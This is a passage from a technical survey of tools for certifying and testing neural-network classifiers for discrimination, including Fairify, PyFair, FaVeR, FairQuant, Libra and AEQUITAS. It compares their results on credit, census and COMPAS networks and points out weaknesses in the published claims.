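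AC8, which has only ten hidden neurons, was among the 24 failures. Two copies of the network together have at most about a million activation patterns, so the number of patterns alone hardly explains a failure after 30 hours. The whole-number inputs probably add to the solving time.

Fairify then got 30 minutes per network on a quad-core desktop computer, with 100 seconds for each call to Z3. It found discriminatory pairs in 19 networks and returned "unknown" for the other six. After finding a pair it went on to further boxes, in random order, so the results also give a partial map of where each network discriminates. These are some of them:

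| Network | Boxes in the domain | Boxes tried | Boxes with a pair | Boxes certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC4 | 201 | 201 | 2 | 199 | 0 |
| GC3 | 201 | 201 | 195 | 6 | 0 |
| BM6 | 510 | 510 | 156 | 354 | 0 |
| BM4 | 510 | 37 | 1 | 30 | 6 |
| AC9 | 16,000 | 741 | 399 | 342 | 0 |
| AC1 | 16,000 | 29 | 8 | 15 | 6 |
| AC4 | 16,000 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

All 19 settled networks were SAT, so Fairify certified no whole network. No correct tool could have certified these 19, since each has a discriminatory pair. The experiment therefore never tested whether Fairify can finish a certificate for a network of realistic size.

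GC4 gives some reason to think it could for the smallest networks. Judging by its average time per box, Fairify went through all 201 boxes in a little over three minutes, and it certified all but two. This seems less likely for the census networks. Fairify tried 29 of AC1's 16,000 boxes and decided 23. At its average of 64 seconds per box, trying all of them would take nearly twelve days, and many would remain undecided.

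One pair among billions of possible people is enough to make a box SAT. The 195 SAT boxes in GC3, 97% of the total, therefore show that discrimination occurs in almost every part of the domain, but not what share of people it affects. Akash and colleagues similarly object that Fairify gives no way to tell which of its counterexamples matter most.

Fairify removed an average of 59% to 96% of the neurons from each bank and credit network, but only 11% to 82% from each census network. AC11 had the lowest average, and Fairify decided none of the nine boxes it tried on that network. Biswas and Rajan say that Fairify can remove less from networks that are both deep and wide.

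A second run on the six unsettled networks doubled both time limits and used smaller boxes. Fairify then found pairs in BM8, AC4 and AC12, which brought the number of settled networks to 22 of 25, while GC5, AC7 and AC11 stayed unknown. AC4 improved the most. The average share of its neurons deleted before solving rose from 67% to 92%, and Fairify decided 19 of 24 boxes, up from none of eight. Smaller boxes make each query easier, but a full certificate requires more of them.

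Biswas and Rajan also ran two relaxed and two targeted queries on every network, with up to an hour for each. Of these 100 runs, 86 found a pair, 14 ended as unknown, and none, even the targeted ones, produced a complete certificate. Kim and colleagues later reran Fairify to compare it with FairQuant, which replaces the solver with bounds.

### Deleting neurons that only seem inactive

Fairify's fourth step can invalidate the guarantee. The tool runs the network on 1,000 random inputs and lists the neurons that never activate. It deletes those whose magnitudes are below the 5th percentile for active neurons in the same layer. Z3 then runs on the remaining network for up to another 100 seconds.

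In the small network with $n$ from 0 to 5, the sum for $h_1$ can reach 2, so interval arithmetic keeps the neuron, but it is active for only two of the 12 possible inputs, $p=1$ with $n=4$ or $n=5$. If the sample missed both and Fairify deleted $h_1$, the reduced network would reject everyone and Z3 would return UNSAT, even though the real network has a discriminatory pair at $n=5$. A sample of 1,000 would be very unlikely to miss both inputs here, but the box that contains AC3's example pair covers about 176 billion possible people, so a sample of that size could miss the inputs that activate a neuron.

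Such an UNSAT answer still holds for the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan therefore suggest replacing the original with the reduced network, and they report that the deletions did not reduce accuracy. For the guarantee to hold, the lender would have to send every applicant in the box to that box's reduced network, whatever the applicant's race or sex. If the lender keeps using the original, the answer is some evidence about it but not proof. A pair that Z3 finds on the reduced network also has to be checked on the original, which takes only two runs.

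According to the paper's table, Fairify resorted to this step for 182 boxes in the 30-minute experiments and got an answer for 48, a success rate of 26%. The paper's text gives 19%. The table doesn't separate these answers from the sound ones, but its counts limit how many results could depend on them. For GC4 the step produced only one answer, so at least 198 of the 199 certified boxes are certified for the original network. Each of the 19 SAT networks has more boxes with a pair than answers from this step, so at least one of its pairs came from a query exactly equivalent to the original.

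The result for AC12, one of the three networks settled in the longer runs, is less clear. Fairify reported pairs in three boxes and three answers from the heuristic step, and these answers may be for the same three boxes. Huang and colleagues later found a pair in AC12 by another method, so the verdict was right either way.

### Certificates for narrower questions

Biswas and Rajan also tried existing verifiers such as Reluplex and Marabou through DNNV, a framework that gives them a common interface. The framework accepted only queries about a single network input, but a fairness query involves two inputs.

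*DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) got around this by merging the two copies into one network with shared unprotected inputs, as Huang and colleagues later did for PyFair. It then used Marabou, an SMT-based solver built for neural networks, on the merged network. The tests covered 120 small networks, each with four hidden layers of 10, 20 or 30 neurons. Half were trained on data altered to be fair, and half on data altered to be biased.

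Each query covered one group of people. The credit queries tested whether age affects the decision for people who have a house, and the COMPAS queries tested whether race affects it for women under 25. Marabou resolved every query, finding pairs in 71 networks and certifying the other 49, including eight of the ten largest COMPAS networks trained on fair data. So exact solving can produce certificates for networks with 120 hidden neurons when the query is narrow enough.

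However, solving time rose steeply with network size. On the COMPAS networks, the average went from under 2 seconds with 10 neurons per layer to over 200 seconds with 30. *DeepGemini* handles wider questions by repeatedly splitting the input domain. When Marabou finds a discriminatory pair in a region, or stops without an answer, the tool cuts the region in half along an unprotected attribute and checks each half. The share of the domain certified so far is then a lower bound on the share free of discriminatory pairs.

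Xie and colleagues ran this for 30 minutes on COMPAS networks with five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, with race as the protected attribute. Their best-performing strategy certified about half of the domain on average. They tried several ways of choosing which attribute to cut, but none was always best. A random choice often did as well as the others, and they recommend trying it first. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes DeepGemini as limited in scalability and Fairify as more efficient, but neither tool's paper tests the two on the same networks.

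### PyCT and one person at a time

Huang and colleagues use *concolic testing*, another name for the dynamic symbolic execution on which SG is based. They start from PyCT, a concolic tester for Python programs. As a program runs, PyCT keeps a formula for each number that expresses it in terms of the inputs. It also adds the condition for each branch not taken to a queue. The solver takes these conditions one by one and tries to find an input that satisfies each. PyCT then runs the program on each input found, which adds more conditions to the queue.

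In a ReLU network, every neuron is a branch. To test one person for discrimination, PyCT treats only the protected attribute as a variable. For the applicant with $p=0$ and $n=5$ in the small network, the sum for $h_1$ is $2p=0$, so the neuron is inactive and PyCT adds the condition $2p>0$ to the queue. The sum for $h_2$ is −3 regardless of $p$, so it adds no condition. The solver returns $p=1$. The network accepts this applicant after rejecting the first, so PyCT reports the pair.

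The method can miss a pair if the queue contains only conditions on neurons. When $n=6$, the sum for $h_1$ is $1+2p$, so the neuron is active for both $p=0$ and $p=1$. The condition $1+2p\le0$ is therefore UNSAT, and the queue is empty. Yet the network rejects the applicant with $p=0$ and accepts the one with $p=1$, because the score rises from 0 to 2 without any neuron changing state. To find such pairs, PyCT must also treat the final test $y>0$ as a branch.

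The published figures suggest that it didn't. The credit network GC4 has ten hidden neurons, and the first run queued ten conditions, which leaves none for the final decision. PyCT tested 1,500 people on this network with sex as the protected attribute. The solver returned UNSAT 15,000 times, ten times per person, and never returned an input. PyCT therefore ran for 14.5 hours without once running the network on the same person with the other sex. Testing every person directly with both sexes would take 3,000 runs of this tiny network.

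PyCT found pairs in 23 of the 25 networks, all except GC4 and GC5, while Fairify found pairs in 19, including GC4. Their budgets were very different. PyCT ran 30 processes in parallel, for as long as 60,809 seconds (nearly 17 hours) on one network, while Fairify had 1,800 seconds on a desktop. PyCT found its pair within 1,800 seconds in 20 networks, one more than Fairify, and Fairify reached 22 with longer runs of an hour each. On this evidence, neither tool is clearly better at finding pairs.

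PyCT did find some pairs that random testing missed. Huang and colleagues estimated how often each network discriminates by drawing 100 people at random, changing each person's protected attribute to a random value, and repeating this 100 times. They found no discrimination this way in BM1 to BM4, where age is protected, but PyCT found a pair in each. One advantage is that the solver can search all ages for a person, whereas each random test tries one. Finding a pair took 13 people and 33 seconds in BM2, but 590 people and ten hours in BM4.

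### PyFair and the two-copy network

PyCT covers only the people it starts from, so it can't certify a network with a large domain. PyFair applies the same procedure to the merged two-copy network and treats the unprotected attributes as variables too. In principle, a single starting input is enough, because working through the queue can reach every path that any pair of people could take. If PyFair empties the queue without finding a discriminatory pair and the encoding is exact, the network is fair.

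Huang and colleagues ran PyFair on the 17 census and credit networks with several protected attributes at once. It found pairs in 15 of them; the exceptions were again GC4 and GC5. Finding the pairs took from 10 seconds for AC10 to more than 11 hours for GC1.

They write that PyFair explored all of GC4's branches in the time available without finding a pair, but they still call the result inconclusive. They were right to be cautious, because Fairify had found people in GC4 who differ only in sex and get different decisions, and such pairs still count when both age and sex are protected. The starting queue again had room only for the neurons' 20 conditions, ten for each of the two copies. Each path then gets one test input, although it can contain both discriminatory and harmless pairs. In the small network, the path on which both copies of $h_1$ are active and both copies of $h_2$ are inactive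 covers $n$ from 6 to 8. If the solver returns $n=7$, the network accepts both applicants, and the search moves on and misses the discriminatory pair at $n=6$. The two tools may also have used different input ranges.

Another experiment used four versions of one census network. The original changed its decision for 9.33% of people in random tests. The other three had been retrained on discriminatory cases generated by two gradient-based search methods, ADF and EIDIG, and their rates were between 1.00% and 2.61%. PyFair found a discriminatory pair in all four, so retraining had reduced discrimination but not eliminated it.

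At a rate of 1%, about 100 random tests are enough to expect a discriminatory case, while PyFair took more than four hours to find one. This is evidence against constraint-based methods often being better than sampling at detecting subtle bias, although Huang and colleagues read the results as support for that view. PyFair was faster on the three retrained networks than on the original, but there is only one time for each network, so the difference may be chance.

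### Five networks that are fair by inspection

The most telling test of PyFair used networks whose fairness was never in doubt. Huang and colleagues took the five credit networks and set every weight on age to zero. Age then can't affect the decision, and anyone who looks at the weights can see this. They also replaced the sigmoid at the end with a direct comparison, so that the solver's constraints would describe the decision exactly. PyFair had 1,800 seconds to prove each network fair with respect to age:

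| Network | Hidden neurons | Conditions in first queue | SAT answers | UNSAT answers | Seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC1 | 50 | 102 | 86 | 145 | 1,800 | unknown |
| GC2 | 100 | 202 | 37 | 175 | 1,800 | unknown |
| GC3 | 9 | 20 | 1,835 | 227 | 1,798 | fair |
| GC4 | 10 | 22 | 382 | 28 | 40 | fair |
| GC5 | 124 | 248 | 1 | 2 | 1,800 | unknown |

SAT here means only that the solver found an input for the next path, not that it found a discriminatory pair. For the first four networks, the queue starts with two conditions per hidden neuron plus two more, presumably the final comparisons that were missing before, one for each copy.

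PyFair proved fairness for the two of the five networks that have ten or fewer hidden neurons. It finished GC3 two seconds before the time limit but took only 40 seconds on GC4, which has one more hidden neuron, so size alone doesn't predict the time. On GC5, the solver returned three answers in half an hour.

The proof that PyFair was searching for is short. If the first layer's weights on protected attributes are all zero, the two copies compute the same sums from the same unprotected attributes. Their first layers therefore have the same outputs, and so do all later layers, so the scores are equal whatever the size of the network.

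Path exploration can't use this argument because it examines neurons only as part of a path. Each query fixes the states of some neurons in both copies, and the solver searches for an input that produces those states. For the small network without the term $2p$, one query might require $h_1$ to be active in the first copy and inactive in the second, which means $n-5>0$ and $n-5\le0$. The solver finds the contradiction at once, but this rules out only that branch, and the tool sends the same contradiction to the solver again each time it comes up on another. Where the two copies agree on every neuron, the path exists, and PyFair has to visit it and show separately that the decisions can't differ there.

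The proof is short if it handles one neuron at a time. Each neuron has two cases: either the shared sum is positive and both copies output it, or it isn't and both output 0. GC1 has 50 neurons, which makes 100 cases. A proof that handles one path at a time needs a separate step for every activation pattern that can occur, and 50 neurons allow up to $2^{50}$ patterns. Huang and colleagues call this growth *path explosion* and see it as the main obstacle to wider verification.

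A tool could recognise these five networks by merging neurons that have identical weights and inputs in both copies, layer by layer, until only one score is left. But trained networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, so this would seldom settle a real query. If age has a tiny but non-zero effect, the tool would need a bound on how much the two copies can differ, which path exploration doesn't provide either.

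Reordering the queue can help find pairs sooner, but it doesn't help with a proof, which still has to deal with every condition in the queue. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025), which builds on PyCT, notes that the original tool can take the oldest condition first, although many conditions inside a network have little bearing on the decision. The paper's method instead ranks conditions by their influence on the output.

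### Ruling out many patterns at once

Exact solvers can avoid some of this repetition by learning from contradictions. *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks* (Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes FaVeR, a tool that uses two solvers. Z3 proposes which neurons are active, and Gurobi checks whether any pair of people fits the proposal. If no pair fits, Z3 receives an explanation of the conflict and avoids every other proposal that contains the same conflict. In a zero-weight network, one such conflict could rule out all patterns in which a given first-layer neuron is active in one copy and inactive in the other.

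The reported results are far better than Fairify's or PyFair's. FaVeR answered the fairness query for all 26 networks tested, 22 from Fairify's collection and four trained on COMPAS data, in at most 26 seconds each. It found discriminatory pairs in 23 and returned UNSAT for GC5, AC4 and a COMPAS network with 600 neurons. If those three answers are right, they are certificates for whole networks, which Fairify never produced.

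At least one of FaVeR's UNSAT answers is doubtful. Fairify's longer run and PyCT both found discriminatory pairs in AC4 with race as the protected attribute, which is also FaVeR's setting. This may be partly because the networks differ. Fayyazi and colleagues report an accuracy of 76.09% for AC4 and 40 neurons for AC9, whereas Biswas and Rajan report 84.86% and 12. The constraints printed in the FaVeR paper also mistakenly require at least one protected attribute to be equal in the two people, when it should differ. With race as the only protected attribute and all other attributes equal, the two people would be identical and every query would be UNSAT. FaVeR does find pairs, so its code must differ from the printed formula, but a reader can't confirm the UNSAT answers from the paper.

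The speed comparison with Fairify is also unreliable. Fayyazi and colleagues report that FaVeR was about 20 times faster on average. But for BM4, BM8 and AC12, their Fairify times match the averages per box in Biswas and Rajan's table to the hundredth of a second, while their FaVeR times are for a whole network.

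## Replacing exact solving with bounds

A tool can certify fairness without computing the exact score of every possible applicant. For example, showing that nobody in a box scores below 1 is enough to prove that the network accepts everyone in it. Several tools therefore replace exact solving with *over-approximation*, which computes a range that is guaranteed to contain every score in the box but may be wider than necessary. To check fairness, they compute one range for each protected group. If both ranges fall on the same side of the threshold, the box contains no discriminatory pair. If they don't, the tool splits the box into smaller ones and tries again.

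### Plain and symbolic bounds

Consider the small network again, with $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(n+2p-5)$, $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(n-8)$ and $y=h_1-h_2-1$, and take the applicants with $p=0$ and $n$ from 8 to 10. For them, $h_1$ lies between 3 and 5 and $h_2$ between 0 and 2. Plain interval arithmetic combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, and the largest with the smallest:

$$3-2-1=0\;\le\; y\;\le\; 5-0-1=4.$$

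Since a score of 0 means rejection, this range decides nothing. But no applicant has $h_1=3$ and $h_2=2$, because the first requires $n=8$ and the second $n=10$. *Symbolic bounds* avoid the problem by keeping each neuron as a formula in the inputs:

$$y=(n-5)-(n-8)-1=2.$$

The shared $n$ cancels, and the network accepts everyone. For $p=1$ the same steps give $y=4$, so the box is certified.

These formulas are exact only while each neuron is either active or inactive throughout the box. If a neuron's sum $a$ can range from $l<0$ to $u>0$, the tool has to enclose the bent ReLU function between straight lines. FairQuant, the tool that Kim and colleagues built, uses two parallel ones:

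$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,a\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(a)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(a-l).$$

The gap between the lines is $-lu/(u-l)$, or about 0.64 for a sum between −1 and 1.8. Cutting boxes helps because a smaller box narrows the sum's range, which shrinks the gap. The gap disappears once the range no longer crosses 0.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* has an example of how much precision plain intervals can lose. Its network computes

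$$y=1-0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+6x_2)-0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-6x_2),$$

with $x_1$ from 0 to 8 and $x_2$ from −1 to 1. Plain intervals give a minimum of −1.8, which would require both neurons to output 14, and no input does that. The true minimum is −0.6. Symbolic bounds with the lines above give −0.96, which is much closer but still not exact. The paper's own tool uses symbolic bounds to adjust a network's last layer, so that it provably treats chosen people the same as anyone who differs from them only in protected attributes.

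### How FairQuant divides the domain

FairQuant starts with the whole domain as one box. It sets the protected attribute to 0 and computes the range of scores, then does the same with the attribute set to 1. There are three possible results:

- *Certified*: both ranges are above 0, or both are below it.
- *Falsified*: one range is above 0 and the other below it, so every pair in the box is discriminatory.
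- *Undecided*: at least one range includes 0.

Falsifying a box is therefore much harder than finding it SAT. If there are more than two protected groups, FairQuant computes a range for each and compares them all.

FairQuant cuts an undecided box in half along the attribute that seems to affect the network's score most. It estimates each attribute's effect by multiplying the width of the attribute's range by an upper bound on how steeply the score can change with it. In the toy hiring network, the interview score ranges from 1 to 5 and has a slope of at most 0.6, which gives 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Years of experience range from 0 to 5 with a slope of at most 0.24, which gives 5 × 0.24 = 1.2. FairQuant therefore cuts along the interview score first.

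The network's 60 possible applicants form 30 pairs. Over the whole domain, the range is −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men, so nothing is decided. For interview scores of 4 and 5, the ranges are 1.49 to 2.65 and 1.0 to 2.36. Everyone in that box gets a yes, which certifies 12 of the 30 pairs. The shares then develop as follows:

| Boxes | Certified | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
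| Whole domain | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Scores 1–3 and 4–5 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Scores 1–2, 3 and 4–5 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| One pair per box | 80% | 16.7% | 3.3% |

Kim and colleagues work through the first three rows. The last row follows from running the network on everyone. In that row, one of the six discriminatory pairs stays undecided because the man in that pair scores exactly 0, which means rejection but isn't below 0.

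The percentages here are based on counts of people. The paper's printed formula instead multiplies the differences between the attributes' upper and lower limits, which would give 25% for interview scores of 4 and 5. The paper's example gives 40%, so the error is probably only in the formula.

Large domains can't be cut down to single pairs, so FairQuant stops after 20 cuts. If a box is still undecided after 15 or more cuts, the tool also draws up to ten people from it at random. If one of them belongs to a discriminatory pair, FairQuant records the pair, stops cutting the box and leaves all of it undecided. On the credit network GC3, a box still holds about 13 billion people after 15 cuts, and finding one discriminatory pair leaves all of them undecided. The certified share is therefore a lower bound on the share of people the network treats fairly, and more cuts could raise that bound.

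### Results on 32 networks

Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant and Fairify on the 25 networks from Biswas and Rajan and on seven COMPAS networks of their own. They used a small machine with two processors and 4 GB of memory, and set a limit of 30 minutes per network, which some of the Fairify runs slightly overshot. FairQuant never needed more than about eight minutes. These are some of the results:

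| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Fairify: certified | Fairify: time | FairQuant: certified | FairQuant: undecided | FairQuant: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC3 | 20 | 9 | 2.98% | 8 min | 58.44% | 41.55% | 6.77 s |
| GC4 | 20 | 10 | 99.00% | 4 min | 99.65% | 0.34% | 0.29 s |
| GC5 | 20 | 124 | 0% | 30 min | 99.80% | 0.19% | 1.24 s |
| BM4 | 16 | 300 | 3.72% | 35 min | 87.03% | 12.96% | 71 s |
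| AC3 | 13 | 50 | 0% | 32 min | 33.29% | 66.70% | 37 s |
| AC5 | 13 | 128 | 0% | 33 min | 19.12% | 80.87% | 4 min |
| COMPAS-7 | 6 | 10,000 | – | out of memory | 97.59% | 0% | 101 s |

FairQuant found discriminatory pairs in all 32 networks, and Fairify found them in 20. Since every network had at least one pair, the experiment couldn't test whether either tool can certify a whole network as fair. Fairify's own experiment had the same limitation.

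The difference on GC3 comes mainly from the size of the boxes. Fairify decided 200 of its 201 boxes, and 194 of them contained a discriminatory pair, so no method could have certified more than about 3.5% of the domain with those boxes. Bounds are fast enough to compute that FairQuant can use far smaller boxes, many of which contain no pair. The difference on AC5 is of another kind, because Fairify found no pair there and certified nothing.

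FairQuant also reports far more discriminatory pairs than Fairify, with 25,963 against 194 on GC3. Both tools stop at the first pair they find in a box, so these counts depend heavily on the number of boxes. Fairify had 201 boxes, so it could report at most 201 pairs.

The falsified share is 0% for all 25 of the older networks, so the pairs found in them must have come from the random draws. The bounds helped by showing where to draw. The best example is GC5, in which Fairify, PyCT and PyFair had all failed to find a pair. FairQuant certified 99.80% of the domain, sampled the rest and found nine pairs, all within 1.24 seconds. FaVeR had returned UNSAT for GC5 and for a COMPAS network with 600 neurons, but FairQuant found pairs in GC5 and in a COMPAS network of that size. This casts more doubt on FaVeR, although the two papers may not have used the same networks and protected attributes.

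How often a network's decision changes across the domain matters more to these results than its number of neurons. BM4 has six times as many hidden neurons as AC3, and more inputs, yet FairQuant certified 87% of BM4's domain and only 33% of AC3's. Networks that give nearly everyone the same answer are easy to certify. GC4 and GC5 have the highest certified shares of the five credit networks and the lowest accuracies, 70.67% and 69.33%. In the German Credit data, 70% of the people are good risks, so a network that approved everyone would be about as accurate.

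The COMPAS networks are much larger, but their domain is tiny. In all seven, the falsified share equals the number of pairs found times 0.16%, or 1/625, which suggests that the five unprotected attributes have only 625 combinations. About a dozen cuts would then isolate any one combination. FairQuant starts to give up on boxes only after 15 cuts, which would explain why it left nothing undecided. Running the network on all 1,250 possible people would also give an exact answer, probably within seconds. The result for 10,000 neurons therefore shows that FairQuant's calculations stay fast on a large network, but it is little evidence that the bounds stay tight over a large domain.

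### Libra and DeepGemini

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) had already argued that the size of the input region matters more than the size of the network. Its tool, Libra, also cuts the domain into boxes and computes bounds for each. Libra certifies a box immediately if only one decision is possible there. If a few neurons could still be either active or inactive, it analyses the remaining activation patterns exactly and measures how much of the box is discriminatory. It leaves a box unanalysed if too many neurons are still undecided when the box reaches a minimum size.

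To test their claim, Urban and colleagues trained census networks of four sizes and gave Libra up to 13 hours for each query on a 12-core machine. One query covered the whole domain. Another covered only white, single people up to the age of about 53 with blue-collar jobs in the private sector, or 0.009% of the domain. The table gives the share of each region that Libra managed to analyse:

| Hidden neurons | Whole domain, plain intervals | Whole domain, symbolic bounds | Narrow group, symbolic bounds |
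|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94.0% | 99.9% in 1 h 29 min | 100% in 3 min |
| 80 | 0.05% | 61.4% in 10 h 25 min | 99.96% in 3 min |
| 320 | 0% | 24.3% in 9 h 42 min | 99.94% in 4 min |
| 1,280 | out of time | out of time | 99.95% in 25 min |

A network 64 times as large took about eight times as long for the narrow group. Over the whole domain, the share fell quickly as the network grew, and plain intervals were almost useless for networks of 80 or more neurons. So a large network is a serious obstacle only when the region is also large.

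Libra can also measure discrimination that researchers have planted. Urban and colleagues took credit data without any discriminatory pairs and gave bad ratings at random to people aged 60 or over who asked for more than €1,000, until a fifth of the records were discriminatory. They trained eight networks on each version of the data, with age as the protected attribute. For loans above €1,000, Libra found discrimination in a median of 23.4% of the input space for networks trained on the altered data, and 6.7% for those trained on the unaltered data. The measure therefore picks up the planted bias, and the 6.7% shows that training on data without discriminatory pairs doesn't guarantee a fair network.

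DeepGemini calls the exact solver Marabou on each piece of the domain and, according to Kim and colleagues, outperforms Libra. FairQuant omits the exact solving step.

### The decision boundary and α,β-CROWN

FairQuant can certify a box only if everyone in it gets the same decision, but a useful network has to switch from no to yes somewhere in the domain. For example, without the term $2p$, the small network is fair and accepts everyone with $n\ge7$, but in a box with $n$ from 4 to 7, both groups have scores on both sides of the threshold. FairQuant has to keep cutting the box until a cut falls between 6 and 7. This takes a few steps with one attribute, but with 13 or 20, the boundary between no and yes can run through a huge number of boxes, and many will still be undecided when the tool reaches its depth limit. The 80.87% left undecided on AC5 may therefore include many people whom the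 network treats fairly.

Checking the two copies of the network together avoids this restriction. Kim and colleagues ran the robustness verifier α,β-CROWN on merged two-copy networks, and it found discriminatory pairs within seconds. They still call the verifier ineffective for certifying fairness, because it stops at the first pair and doesn't report what share of the domain is fair.

This criticism seems too harsh, because the networks do have discriminatory pairs and α,β-CROWN quickly gave the right answer to a yes-or-no question. Running it on one box at a time, as Fairify does with Z3, could give shares, but Kim and colleagues don't report trying this. They also give no figures for the test, so α,β-CROWN's speed can't be compared with FairQuant's.

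Proving that a merged network is fair is a harder task for a general verifier, because such a tool isn't designed to use the fact that the two copies have the same weights. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

for inputs between 0 and 1. They give two copies the same input, so the outputs must be equal. But the sum of the second neuron crosses 0, and if a tool approximates this neuron separately in each copy, the two errors don't cancel. Subtracting the results gives a difference anywhere from −1 to 1.

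### Bounding the difference directly

The alternative to exact solving is to compute a range for the difference between the two copies of the network at each neuron. In Athavale and colleagues' example, the difference starts at 0 and stays there, which proves that the outputs are equal.

The small network shows what this could do for fairness. Let one copy have $p=0$ and the other $p'=1$. The two sums for $h_1$ always differ by exactly 2, whatever $n$ is. ReLU never reverses a difference or makes it larger, so $h_1'-h_1$ lies between 0 and 2. The other neuron doesn't depend on $p$, so for everyone in the domain

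$$0\le y'-y\le 2.$$

A discriminatory pair can therefore exist only where $-2<y\le0$. Bounding each copy separately gives $h_1$ a range of 0 to 5 and $h_1'$ a range of 0 to 7, so $h_1'-h_1$ could be anything from −5 to 7.

Without the term $2p$, every difference is 0, and a single pass through the layers proves the network fair for everyone, including people at the boundary. PyFair couldn't use this short proof on the credit networks with zero weights on age. If age had a tiny effect, the differences would be small, and only people close to the threshold would still need checking.

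Most work on such methods has concerned properties other than fairness. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) linked two copies of a network to bound how far apart their outputs can be when their inputs are close. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) tightened bounds by using dependencies among up to 50 runs of a network. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) compared two different networks on the same input, and Athavale and colleagues built on its method.

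Two tools from 2026 apply the idea to global robustness, which requires that no two nearby inputs get very different results. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, which first uses an existing method, RaVeN, to bound the differences between two copies of the network layer by layer. If the bounds are too loose, SABRE picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, according to which copy has the larger input sum at that neuron. In each case the difference after the ReLU must lie between 0 and the difference before it, which tightens the bounds. Ordinary verifiers instead split on whether a neuron is active in one of the copies.

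On 230 problems from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, RaVeN on its own solved 42. Splitting on differences solved another 67 within seven minutes each, while two methods that split on single neurons added 12 and 9. But on networks that classify CIFAR images, splitting on differences added 23, fewer than the 28 and 31 added by the other two methods. It did worst there when the two inputs had to be very close together, and beat the other two at the largest distance tested. SABRE is sound but incomplete, because even after every possible split, the difference is only known to lie within a range.

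Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, checks that no two nearby inputs get different classes, with a confidence threshold like the one described for ε-fairness. One of their networks recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings and has 500 hidden neurons. For changes of up to 0.001 in each input, on a scale from −1 to 1, TwoSafe proved the property over the whole domain in 1.4 seconds, without any splitting. On a particle-physics network with only 16 inputs and 80 neurons, it ran for two hours without an answer at a confidence threshold of 0.6, but needed less than a second at 0.9. Here too, neither the number of inputs nor the number of neurons predicts the difficulty. The activity network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which may have made it easier to verify.

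*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) presented an earlier tool that covered both robustness and fairness. The tool used Marabou and had been tested on networks with at most 15 neurons. It ran out of memory on the activity network. Neither SABRE nor TwoSafe has been tested on a fairness query in its experiments, so the gain for fairness is still unmeasured.

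A fairness query would be easier than these tests in one respect, because only the protected attributes differ between the two people. With a single yes-or-no attribute, every difference in the first layer's sums is a known constant. But the query would also be harder because that attribute changes by its whole range, whereas TwoSafe's tests allow changes of at most 0.5% of a range in most cases and 5% in one.

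Splitting also needs more care under ε-fairness, because a cut at age 40 would separate a 39-year-old from a 41-year-old. TwoSafe makes the two halves overlap slightly, so that every pair of nearby inputs falls within at least one half.

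## Heuristic search for discriminatory pairs

A heuristic search tests one person at a time and uses the results to decide whom to test next, whereas solvers and bounds cover a whole region of inputs at once. Each test takes very little computation, so the difficulty is choosing people whose tests will reveal discrimination.

### The cost of one test

To test one person, a tool runs the model on that person's record with each possible value of the protected attributes and compares the decisions. In *NeuronFair*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a network on census data. It has 13 inputs, one output, and hidden layers of 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 neurons, with 3,556 weights in total. A run uses each weight once, so testing a pair takes two runs of 3,556 multiplications each.

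Two copies of this network have 248 hidden neurons, so a solver might have to consider up to $2^{248}$ activation patterns. A run produces only one pattern per copy, because the person's attributes are known numbers and every weighted sum can be calculated without splitting into cases. Doubling the size of every hidden layer increases the number of multiplications in a run about 3.5 times, to 12,552, while the upper limit on patterns rises to $2^{496}$.

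Many searches also use the *gradient*, which gives the rate at which the model's score changes with each input. The usual algorithm for computing it, backpropagation, works backwards through the same weights that produce the score, so computing a gradient takes about as long as running the model a few times.

The number of protected combinations also affects how much computation a search needs. The editor tool *FairLint-DL* treats four attributes in the census data as protected, with 71 ages, 5 races, 2 sexes and 42 countries. Trying every combination for one person would take 29,820 runs. This would take less than a second on a network this small, but a large model would need a lot of computation.

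### Random sampling and local changes

THEMIS, the tool that Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, introduced, is the simplest of these searches:

1. Draw a random valid value for each unprotected attribute.
2. Run the model with every combination of protected values.
3. Record whether the decision changes.
4. Repeat, and report the share of inputs for which it changed.

The search does not require the right decision for any of these people, because two different decisions for a pair already count as a failure. In the small network from the section on constraints, a randomly drawn $n$ gives a discriminatory pair with probability 2/11.

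THEMIS can skip some tests because the share of discriminatory inputs can only grow as more attributes become protected. A pair that differs only in race also counts when race and sex are both protected. So if the share for race alone exceeds the tester's limit, THEMIS doesn't need to test race and sex together. Galhotra and colleagues report that this property makes test suites smaller by two to three orders of magnitude.

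The share applies to random combinations of attributes, which *FairLay-ML* (2023) notes are unlikely to resemble the real population. A model that discriminates against 13% of possible applicants may discriminate against a much larger or smaller share of actual applicants.

Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, added a second phase. Their tool, AEQUITAS, assumes that a small change to a person rarely changes the model's output much, so the neighbours of a discriminatory case are probably discriminatory too. It works as follows:

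1. In the global phase, sample at random and keep every discriminatory case.
2. In the local phase, take one of these cases, pick an unprotected attribute and add or subtract 1.
3. Test the new person with every protected value, and record any discrimination.
4. Continue from the new person, whether or not the test found anything.

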